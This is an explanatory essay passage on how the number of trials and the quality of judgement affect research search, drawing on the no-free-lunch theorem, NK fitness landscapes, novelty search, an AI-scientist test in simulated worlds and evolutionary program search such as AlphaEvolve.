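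In practice, r can be very low. Girotra and colleagues asked 44 students in groups of four to invent products for other students, such as sports equipment or dormitory furniture. In one format, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Each group then chose and ranked its five best ideas. A separate panel of 41 business students rated the business value of all 443 ideas from 1 to 10, and 88 other students rated how likely they were to buy each product.

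The groups whose members began alone had about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for the other groups. Their average idea scored only 0.27 points higher for business value, but their best five scored 0.85 points higher, as the model predicts for a larger number of draws. Most of this advantage disappeared when the groups chose their own top five. Those ideas averaged 4.63, slightly below the 4.79 average of all their ideas and far below the 6.03 average of their true top five.

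The correlation between the groups' own rankings and the outside ratings was 0.16 to 0.18 for groups whose members began by working alone, and 0.08 to 0.10 for the others. At 0.18, a group's favourite of 28 ideas is on average about 0.37 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two ideas picked at random and properly tested. The students had only five minutes to choose and were judging their own ideas, so experienced researchers may do much better.

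People can also misjudge the ideas that matter most. The Bing change that raised revenue by 12% was one of hundreds of proposals and would have taken an engineer only a few days. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, report that managers gave it a low priority, so nobody worked on it. When tails are heavy, a correlation across all ideas is a poor guide to how well people judge the outstanding ones. The important measure is the share of outstanding ideas that survive the screen. If a screen keeps a tenth of all ideas but half of the outstanding ones, each test is worth five random ones, but no amount of testing among the survivors can recover the outstanding ideas it rejected.

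A noisy final test causes the same kind of loss, because r then describes the test itself.

### Does generating and selecting have poor returns?

One sceptical view is that an AI system gains very little from generating more proposals and picking the best one. On this view, the returns are worse than logarithmic for most sensible distributions of ideas, so thinking longer about which experiment to run can't replace learning from running experiments.

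The claim is right for the normal distribution. Between 100 and a million draws, the logarithm of the number of draws triples, but the expected best slightly less than doubles, from 2.51 to 4.86 standard deviations above the average. For the exponential distribution, the returns are almost exactly logarithmic. The claim is wrong for a Pareto distribution, because the expected best grows as a power of the number of draws. If the shape parameter a is 2.5, going from 100 draws to a million makes the best idea about 40 times as good.

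However, that figure assumes that the searcher can recognise the best idea. A system that doesn't test its proposals has to rely on its own predictions. If quality is normally distributed and r is 0.2, increasing the number of proposals from 100 to a million raises the expected quality of the chosen one from 0.50 to 0.97 standard deviations above the average, which hardly justifies generating 10,000 times as many. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the gain could be much larger, but only if the predictions pick out the rare outliers, which people at Bing failed to do. The sceptical view is therefore a much stronger objection to choosing among untested proposals than to running many cheap tests.

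The model also assumes that every idea is an independent draw, whereas people and AI systems can refine earlier proposals. In the student experiment, ideas that built on the one before were no better on average, and by one analysis they were worse. But the students got no test results between ideas. An agent that scores each attempt before making the next has much more information to build on.

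## Why not simply try everything?

If extra trials always help, a group with few candidates could in principle test them all and need no judgement. A firm that has written 20 headlines, for example, can test all 20. When the candidates are combinations of things, testing them all soon becomes impossible even if trials keep getting cheaper, because the number of combinations grows far faster than any budget.

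Suppose a chemist has 40 ingredients and only has to decide whether to include each one. There are 2^40 possible mixtures, or about 1.1 trillion, and testing one per second would take about 35,000 years. A laboratory a thousand times as fast would finish in 35 years, but ten more ingredients would multiply the number of mixtures by 1,024 and cancel the gain.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built an economic model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. His example, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, was Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the other parts of his light bulb to find a filament. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If about 1% of those pairs each lead to a useful new idea, the total rises to 149 ideas and 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested. Each round of successes leaves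 more untested pairs than the round before.

Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn the many possible ideas into usable ones. Cheap AI experiments would ease that limit. But the number of possible pairs of ideas soon exceeds what any budget can test, so someone or something still has to choose which to test.

Combinations can also make up for a thin tail. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) showed that an economy can keep growing exponentially on thin-tailed ideas if the number of draws grows combinatorially. If quality is normally distributed, the best of the roughly one million mixtures that can be made from 20 ingredients is on average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With 40 ingredients the best is about 7 above, but finding it requires testing about a trillion mixtures.

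In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asks why a company with enough chips couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. An AI model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, a number about 3 trillion digits long. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too wide for light to have crossed since the universe began.

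Yet companies do train very large models while testing only a tiny share of the possible settings, because training repeatedly adjusts the settings in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Random testing can also work in a huge space. If one mixture in a hundred were good, 300 random tests would have about a 95% chance of finding one among the trillion. But good candidates are usually extremely rare in a large space, so a search has to find them faster than random testing would.

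### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search methods perform the same when averaged over all possible problems. They define a problem as a finite list of candidates with a score for each, and a search method as a rule that uses the scores so far to pick the next untested candidate. Averaged over all such problems, moving towards better candidates works no better than moving towards worse ones or picking at random.

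In symbols, let f be a problem, m the number of tests, d a particular sequence of m scores, and a and b any two methods. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Every sequence of scores is equally common under both methods, so any measure of performance that depends only on the scores has the same average.

A small case shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. The table shows the scores that three methods would get in their first two tests.

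| Scores of A, B, C | Test A, then B | Test B, then C | Test A, then B if A scored 1, otherwise C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each method's first two tests both return 0 in exactly two of the eight problems, though not the same two for every method. In the other six, each method finds a 1 within two tests.

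No cleverer method can do better. Whichever candidate a method tests first scores 1 in four of the eight problems and 0 in the other four. Either result leaves four possible problems, in which each untested candidate scores 1 twice and 0 twice, so the first result gives no information about what to test next. The same argument works for n candidates and s possible scores, where each sequence of m scores occurs in exactly s^(n − m) of the s^n problems. The rule against repeats matters because a method that tested A twice would find a 1 in only four of the eight problems.

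The theorem also applies to an expert who picks the order of tests by instinct, because that is a search method too. Over all possible problems, the expert does no better than random testing, so the theorem doesn't prove that research needs expert judgement, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

### Why some searches still beat chance

The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but some real problems are more likely than others. Suppose exactly one of the three candidates works. That leaves three possible problems, and testing any two candidates finds the working one in two of them. If a chemist knows that C never works, only two problems remain. Testing A and B then succeeds in both, while testing A and C succeeds in only one.

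These cases differ in whether the set of problems is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. The set of three problems is closed. Once the chemist rules out C, it no longer is, because moving the 1 from B to C produces an excluded problem. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all problems in a set are equally likely, every method has the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

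Few sets of problems are closed. With three candidates that score 0 or 1, there are 255 possible sets, and Igel and Toussaint's formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives only 15 closed ones. With eight candidates, the share falls to about 4 in 10^75. But real problems aren't a set drawn at random, so these shares don't show how likely they are to form a closed set. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) makes a similar objection to a related calculation.

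Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that real candidates usually have neighbours. A dose of 51 milligrams is next to a dose of 50, and their scores rarely differ as much as those of the best and worst doses. Some shuffles of the scores would put the best dose next to the worst. The set of realistic dosing problems is therefore not closed under shuffling, and some search methods outperform others on it.

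Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems are uneven and describes the even average as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. A method does well on real problems if it suits the likely ones, because its performance on each problem is weighted by how likely that problem is. But Wolpert also warns that unevenness alone doesn't justify any particular method. If the chemist knows that one of the three candidates never works but has no idea which, every order of testing again succeeds two times in three on average. The knowledge helps only if it is specific enough to change the order.

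Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that even a very general preference for simplicity helps a great deal in learning to predict from examples, where a similar theorem holds. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, but a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by even ten bits, so averaging evenly over all datasets means averaging mostly over noise that nobody could learn from, whereas real datasets compress well.

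Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to produce, and this bias was stronger in the larger versions. Networks designed for images also predicted airline delays and clicks from tables of data. The researchers conclude that the theorems are not an argument against automating science.

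This largely agrees with Wolpert, who had already written that arguments from simplicity assume a prior and are therefore consistent with his theorem. A preference for simplicity helps much less with search, though exactly how much is an open question.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) assumes that simple problems are more likely than complicated ones. Under that assumption, some search methods beat others, but the expected number of tests needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, because some problems are simple to describe but hard to search. If exactly one of n candidates works and the rest give no clue to where it is, any method needs (n + 1)/2 tests on average, or about 500 million for a billion candidates. The constant of proportionality could be tiny in practice, so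 this is mainly a theoretical limit, but it shows that a general taste for simplicity can't replace knowledge of where to look.

### A language model brings a prior

A search that reliably beats chance needs a prior that suits its problems. A language model gets such a prior by learning from text that people wrote. A standard keyboard has 95 characters, so there are about 10^198 possible strings of 100 characters, and almost none of them would run as a program. A language model asked for a program of that length usually writes one that looks like a programmer's work, so it excludes nearly all of those strings before the first trial.

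Sampling a model a thousand times is therefore very different from blind search. The success of Anthropic's agents is evidence that many trials can replace some of the fine judgement needed to choose between plausible ideas. But all the agents had the knowledge that made those ideas plausible, so their success is no evidence that trials can replace that knowledge.

A strong prior can also make the right idea very unlikely to be sampled. If a model proposes the idea once in a thousand samples, 3,000 samples will probably include it, but if it does so once in a billion, a group needs three billion. Running more agents on the same model doesn't change the chance per sample. Trammell warns that copies of today's AI systems have much the same biases. In his example, quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects later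 AI teams to become more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

A wrong prior can be worse than none. The chemist who believes that C never works will test A and B. If A is actually the one that never works, that choice succeeds only half the time, while picking two at random succeeds two thirds of the time.

### What happens when the prior is wrong?

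The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, ran a test of this kind. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built an AI scientist called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that made experiments turn out completely differently than they would on Earth, so remembered facts would often mislead the model.

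Albert is a loop of language-model agents with different jobs. An Explorer makes the first observations with the world's three to six simulated instruments. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director chooses an experiment, and a Technician runs it. A Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long. The loop repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

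The researchers ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules found in its best run. On cause and effect, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds had some rules that no model found. Scores rose sharply among models released over the previous six months.

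So a model can discover rules that contradict what it learned in training, at least in a small world. This is probably because the altered worlds contradicted only part of the models' prior. The facts the models had learned were wrong, but general habits still worked, such as changing one thing at a time and looking for a compact set of rules, which each world had.

Feedback also matters, because a model that gets no experimental results keeps sampling from the same wrong prior. A single experiment can rule out many hypotheses at once. If a thousand rules are equally plausible and each experiment eliminates half of those that remain, about ten experiments identify the right one.

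The test has several weaknesses. Rowstron and Chadha describe no control world with ordinary laws, so we can't tell how much the strange laws lowered the scores. Counting the best of three runs inflates every model's score. A model with a 50% chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules per run but about 3.4 in its best of three. Wrong rules carry no penalty, so a model could submit extra guesses. The researchers keep the details of the worlds secret to stop them from entering training data. They also wonder whether worlds that AI models help to build might favour those models.

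The second experiment returns to the problem of the 40 ingredients, which Albert could mix in any proportions to make the best material. Even with only three possible amounts of each, there would be about 12 quintillion mixtures. Albert could run 15 tests without penalty, but later ones lowered the final score. The measurements were noisy, so a good reading could be luck.

When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini often wrote programs that screened huge numbers of simulated mixtures, and many of those programs ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 more often made small changes to its best mixture so far. In one run, this improved the material substantially, and the model stopped after 21 experiments. Small changes can only work this well if similar mixtures tend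 to have similar quality.

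## When does step-by-step improvement get stuck?

GPT-5.4's method of making small changes and testing them is what programmers call hill-climbing, and Karpathy's overnight loop works the same way. It can cross an enormous search space in few trials because every trial starts from the best result yet. But it stops at the first local optimum it reaches, where more trials of the same kind gain nothing. How soon it gets stuck, and how good the result is at that point, depend on how strongly the parts of the problem affect one another.

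### Parts that depend on one another

*The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) gives a small example with three parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the states of all three parts, and the score is the average of these contributions.

| States of the three parts | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
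| 001 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 |

Suppose a search starts at 000, changes one part at a time and accepts the first improvement it finds. It might move to 001, then 011, then 111, raising the score from 0.47 to 0.70. Changing any one part of 111 lowers the score, so the search stops there. The best combination, 100, scores 0.83 and is one change from the start.

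This example is a case of the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed to study evolution. N is the number of parts, here 3, and K is the number of other parts that affect each part's contribution, here 2. The model assigns each part a random contribution for every combination of its own state and the states of those K other parts.

If K is 0, each part has a better state and a worse one, whatever the other parts do. The landscape has a single peak, and every uphill path leads to it. A random starting point has about half its parts in the worse state, so the climb takes N/2 steps on average.

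If K is N − 1, every part affects every other, and changing one part redraws all the contributions. A combination's score then gives no information about its neighbours' scores. A combination is a local optimum if it beats all N of its neighbours, and since any of these N + 1 combinations is equally likely to be the best, the probability is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N combinations, so the landscape has on average

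2^N / (N + 1)

local optima. That is about 93 for 10 parts. For the chemist's 40 ingredients, it is about 27 billion.

Climbs on such a landscape are short. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) shows that each improvement halves, on average, the share of neighbours that are better still. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of neighbours. A searcher that tests all the neighbours and moves to the best one stops sooner, after fewer than two steps on average.

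To see what happens between the extremes, Kauffman and Weinberger simulated 100 climbs for each of many values of N and K. These are their results for 96 parts, where a random combination scores 0.5 on average.

| K | Average number of steps | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 21.6 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 9.3 | 0.62 |
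| 95 | 5.1 | 0.58 |

A little interaction helps, because it creates higher peaks that a climb can still reach. Heavy interaction removes almost all the benefit of climbing. About one random combination in 300 scores at least the 0.58 that a climb then reaches, and the climber has to test all 96 neighbours of its last combination just to learn that it is stuck, so testing combinations at random would have done about as well. When K is 4, fewer than one random combination in ten trillion would match the 0.72 that a climb reaches on average.

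This gets worse in larger problems if each part also interacts with more of the others. When every part affects every other, the average end score falls from about 0.66 with 8 parts to 0.58 with 96, although the best combination in the landscape doesn't seem to get any worse. Kauffman and Weinberger call this decline a complexity catastrophe. It doesn't happen if each part still depends on only a few others as the number of parts grows. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) found that the distribution of local optima is also particularly sensitive to which parts affect which.

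K also determines whether finding one good peak helps a searcher find others. When K is 2, the highest peaks lie close together, and more starting points lead to them than to lower peaks. Chen and Tang (2025) prove in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* that when each part depends on a fixed fraction of the others, the number of near-best combinations with almost nothing in common grows exponentially with N. When these combinations are close enough to the global maximum, no path of small changes connects them while staying near the top.

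Nobody knows K for most real problems. Kauffman and Weinberger tried to estimate it for antibodies, which the immune system improves through a series of small mutations. Biologists had observed six to eight of these mutations per antibody, and the model produces climbs of that length if K is about 40. With that K, it also predicts that 1 to 2% of an early antibody's variants are better than the original, which roughly agrees with experiments. But Kauffman and Weinberger chose K to fit the length of the climb, and they note that nobody had shown that mature antibodies are local optima.

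### How far to step

A searcher stuck on a low peak can take longer steps. In the example, changing the second and third parts of 111 together gives 100. The searcher can also accept a temporary loss by moving first to 110, which scores 0.63, and then to 100. The review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* also suggests allowing some downhill steps in order to reach higher peaks.

The best step length depends on how quickly scores change with distance. Moving one metre in the Alps barely changes a person's altitude, but moving 50 kilometres could put them at any altitude. Kauffman and Levin use this comparison to explain that a long enough jump is equivalent to a random draw, however smooth the landscape is nearby.

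The best length also depends on how good the current position is. Suppose there are 96 parts, K is 4 and scores are normally distributed. Changing one part redraws about 5 of the 96 contributions, and changing ten parts redraws about 41. From an average combination, both kinds of change improve the score half the time, but ten-part changes gain about 2.6 times as much per test because they move the score further. From a combination five standard deviations above average, a redrawn contribution is usually worse than the old one. One-part changes still improve the score about one time in five, while ten-part changes do so less than one time in 200. One-part changes therefore gain about 30 times as much per test as ten-part changes.

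So a searcher should take long steps at first and shorter ones as its results improve. Kauffman and Levin reached a similar conclusion, and Kauffman and William Macready later applied the idea to companies searching for better technology.

A search that uses only long jumps soon becomes very slow. Each improvement lands, on average, halfway between the current rank and the top, so the wait for the next one doubles every time. A search that tests one candidate per round needs about a thousand rounds to make 10 improvements and about a million to make 20. Kauffman and Levin confirmed the pattern in simulated gene networks and in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. When they compared shorter steps, searches that made one change at a time improved quickly and then stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three changes kept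 improving for longer, but those that made four were slower than those that made three.

### Making many changes at once

If a hundred agents each find an improvement to the same program, applying all hundred can give a worse result than applying one. In the three-part example, 101 scores 0.40. Changing only the first part raises the score to 0.50, changing only the second raises it to 0.70, and changing only the third raises it to 0.83. Changing all three gives 010, which scores 0.43, because each gain depends on the other parts staying as they were.

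Macready, Siapas and Kauffman (1996), in *Criticality and Parallelism in Combinatorial Optimization*, studied this effect in the travelling salesman problem and in models related to the NK model. Solutions improved as local search became more parallel, but past a threshold they quickly became no better than those of random search. They describe this change as a phase transition, like water freezing.

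If K is 0, there is no such threshold, because the best state of each part doesn't depend on the others. A group could test all 96 changes in one round and reach the peak by applying every one that helped at once. The more the parts interact, the fewer changes a group can safely make at once.

The threshold applies to simultaneous changes to one shared candidate. A hundred agents that each work on a separate copy don't interfere with one another, but the problem returns when someone merges their work. Testing each merged version avoids it, but requires extra trials that have to run one after another.

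### Scores that lead away from the goal

On a rugged landscape, one candidate's score may be a poor guide to its neighbours' scores. A deceptive problem is worse, because following the score leads the search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers out. To escape, they must push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. A research idea that needs long development before it works poses a similar problem, because its rivals do better in early tests.

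Lehman and Stanley tested deception with simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot, which had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. Evolutionary search changed the networks over many generations, with up to 250,000 trials per run. In the objective-driven version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends that ran towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one could score well.

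The alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It gives a robot a high score for finishing far from where earlier robots and the rest of its generation finished. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, a robot that finishes there gets a very low score. A third version gave robots random scores.

| Test | Objective-driven | Novelty search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that reached the goal | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
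| Medium maze, average trials needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | No figure |
| Hard maze, runs that reached the goal | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move much further from the goal before it can reach it, and scoring robots by their distance to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. The objective-driven search usually failed even though it preserved variety by limiting competition between unlike networks.

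Novelty search had a smaller advantage in a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from objective-driven search. More than 40% of the objective-driven runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps before the end of the test.

Stanley also gives the example of Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by choosing which ones reproduce. One visitor's line of images led to a picture of a skull. When a program tried to evolve the same picture by rewarding similarity to it, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. In slides from a 2014 workshop, Stanley explains that the images that led to the skull didn't look like a skull, and that people chose them because they found them interesting for other reasons. In this case, the intermediate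 steps came from human taste rather than from more trials.

### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search worked in the closed mazes because the walls limited where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could get high novelty scores by wandering to new spots in the empty space outside, which did not help them learn to navigate the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5% of runs, not significantly more than the 2% for the objective-driven search.

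Most research problems are more like the open maze than the closed one. Almost any of the chemist's trillion mixtures is new in some way, so rewarding novelty would do little to narrow the search. Rewarding novelty helps only if many candidates produce the same few kinds of behaviour and someone can describe behaviour in a way that separates the useful kinds.

Choosing that description takes judgement. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished, which suits a maze because solving it means finishing in a particular place. A cruder description, which divided the hard maze into 16 squares and treated all finishing places in a square as the same, still worked but took about three times as many trials. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because robots in very different parts of the maze counted as the same.

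Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it finds one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough solution and then improving that solution with an ordinary score. They say they aren't claiming that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective.

### What breadth adds

| Landscape | Restarting from new places | Longer jumps | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, one peak | Every climb ends at the same peak | Help early, waste trials near the top | All end at the same peak |
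| Moderately rugged | Finds better peaks | Help early and when a climb is stuck | Can keep several peaks in play |
| Fully random | Equivalent to more random tests | No better or worse than short steps | Equivalent to more random tests |
| Deceptive | Works occasionally, at great cost | Help only if they land past the misleading region | Help little if all follow the same score |

The value of restarts on a rugged landscape depends on how much the peaks differ in height. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 parts and a K of 8, end scores averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 climbs would be about 0.76. That is probably too high, because each simulated climb was on a different landscape, and climbs on the same landscape are likely to vary less.

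Restarting a search can take a very large number of trials when the score is deceptive, as it is in the hard maze. Three of 40 objective-driven runs succeeded, so a group would need about 39 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Each failed run used all 250,000 trials, so the average was more than three million trials per success. Novelty search averaged about 42,000, including the trials from its one failure. Choosing a better score therefore cut the number of trials needed by a factor of about 75. Even 42,000 trials would cost $210,000 at $5 each, so both methods need extremely cheap trials.

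### Should searchers share their results?

A team that shares every result can spread a good idea quickly, but its members may all end up on the same peak. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this with groups of problem-solvers on NK landscapes. Each member copied a connected colleague's solution if it was better, and otherwise tried a small change to their own. Groups in which results spread quickly did better at first, but everyone soon copied the same solution. Groups with fewer connections kept a variety of solutions for longer and eventually found better ones.

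Experiments with people give a more mixed picture. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) reported on 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the problem had features that researchers thought would favour slow ones. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) also studied groups of 16, and found that members of tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. In *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) gave 1,620 people tasks in which they had to abandon a poor solution for a very different one. Of the seven kinds of network they compared, they found advantages in centralized ones, where a few members connect the rest.

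Philosophers of science have used models to debate whether limiting communication helps scientists learn which of several options is best. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but that it also takes longer to reach the right answer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* showed that limited communication helps only in a narrow range of the model's settings, where learning is hard. These models have no landscape of peaks, so this finding doesn't apply directly to Lazer and Friedman's result.

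Limiting communication is therefore most likely to help when a problem has many peaks, the group has time to keep searching and members tend to copy the current leader. This would be much easier to test with AI agents than with people, because a laboratory can run the same team on the same problem many times with the shared forum switched on or off. Switching it off would stop the copying, but agents built on the same model would still share a prior and might climb the same peak without communicating.

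## What have AI systems that evolve programs discovered?

Google DeepMind, Sakana AI and others have built evolutionary searches in which a language model alters programs and an evaluator scores the results. These systems usually keep several separate groups of candidates so that the search does not converge on one local optimum. They have improved some mathematical records, one of which had stood for 56 years, and Google runs some of the resulting programs in its data centres. They work on problems whose outcomes can be graded, where broad search should do best, so they are a good place to study how much of a discovery comes from the number of trials and how much from the people who set up the search.

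### How the loop works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies an evaluator and a working first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the code that the system may change. The person can add instructions, formulas or relevant papers. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
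2. It puts those programs, their scores and the instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, usually as a list of lines to replace and their replacements.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often on small, easy tests first so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores and can become parents in later rounds.

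AlphaEvolve combines Gemini 2.0 Flash, which quickly produces many candidates, with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but occasionally suggests something much better.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, which could change only one short function at a time. It used a weaker model and needed on the order of a million samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Every four hours, FunSearch cleared the worse half of its groups of programs and restarted them with the best programs from the surviving groups.

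FunSearch's main success was on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three positions in each dimension. FunSearch evolved a function that ranked the points, and a fixed piece of code added them to the set in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found it, so at that rate a 95% chance of finding it would require about 104 runs.

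The researchers also used FunSearch to estimate how fast the largest sets grow with the number of dimensions. FunSearch first raised the best lower limit on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and saw that it treated the dimensions symmetrically, in four groups of three. When they restricted the search to symmetric candidates, a much smaller space, the limit rose to 2.2202. Most of the gain came after people looked at a result and decided where to search next.

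### Why evolve a program that searches?

A call to a language model costs far more than checking one candidate answer, so for the same money an ordinary search program can check vastly more candidates than a model can generate. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve addresses this by evolving programs that search for an answer, rather than programs that build one directly. Each program is given the best answer found so far and a fixed time to search, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best answer it finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of tests.

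Early in the search, the best programs make large gains from a poor starting point, while later ones make fine adjustments to an answer that is already good. The final answer often comes from a chain of such programs. The evolutionary loop therefore arrives at the schedule that suits rugged landscapes, with long steps first and shorter ones later.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them, improved it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the matched answers were probably optimal already. AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had beaten it in this setting. The program that found the new method resulted from 15 successive changes.

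### Packing 26 circles

Circle packing is a small problem that makes the loop easy to follow. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. An answer gives two coordinates and a radius for each circle, 78 numbers in all. The evaluator checks that no circle crosses an edge or overlaps another, then adds up the radii.

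A crude first program might put 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5 × 5 grid, so that their radii sum to 2.5, and fit the last circle into a gap between four others. That gap has room for a radius of about 0.041, which brings the total to about 2.541.

One useful change is to have the search choose only the 52 coordinates of the centres. Once these are fixed, a standard calculation called a linear program gives the best possible radii. It maximises their sum while ensuring that the radii of any two circles don't add up to more than the distance between their centres, and that no radius exceeds the distance from its centre to the nearest edge. *ExpEvolve* (2026) uses this version of the problem.

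Another change might improve the centres by hill-climbing, and a later one could add simulated annealing, which at first accepts some moves that make the layout worse, then accepts fewer over time. *EvoAlloc* (2026) gives an evolved program that combines all of these. It builds several starting layouts, including a hexagonal one and one that concentrates on the corners. It runs up to 35,000 annealing steps on each, refines the result, solves the linear program and keeps the layout with the highest total.

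According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the best known total of the 26 radii before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, reached 2.63598, which is less than 0.1% above the earlier record. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allowed no overlap and ShinkaEvolve's allowed overlaps of up to 0.0000001, but this difference is too small to explain ShinkaEvolve's lead of about 0.00012. Shrinking every radius by 0.0000001 would remove any overlap and reduce the total by only 0.0000026.

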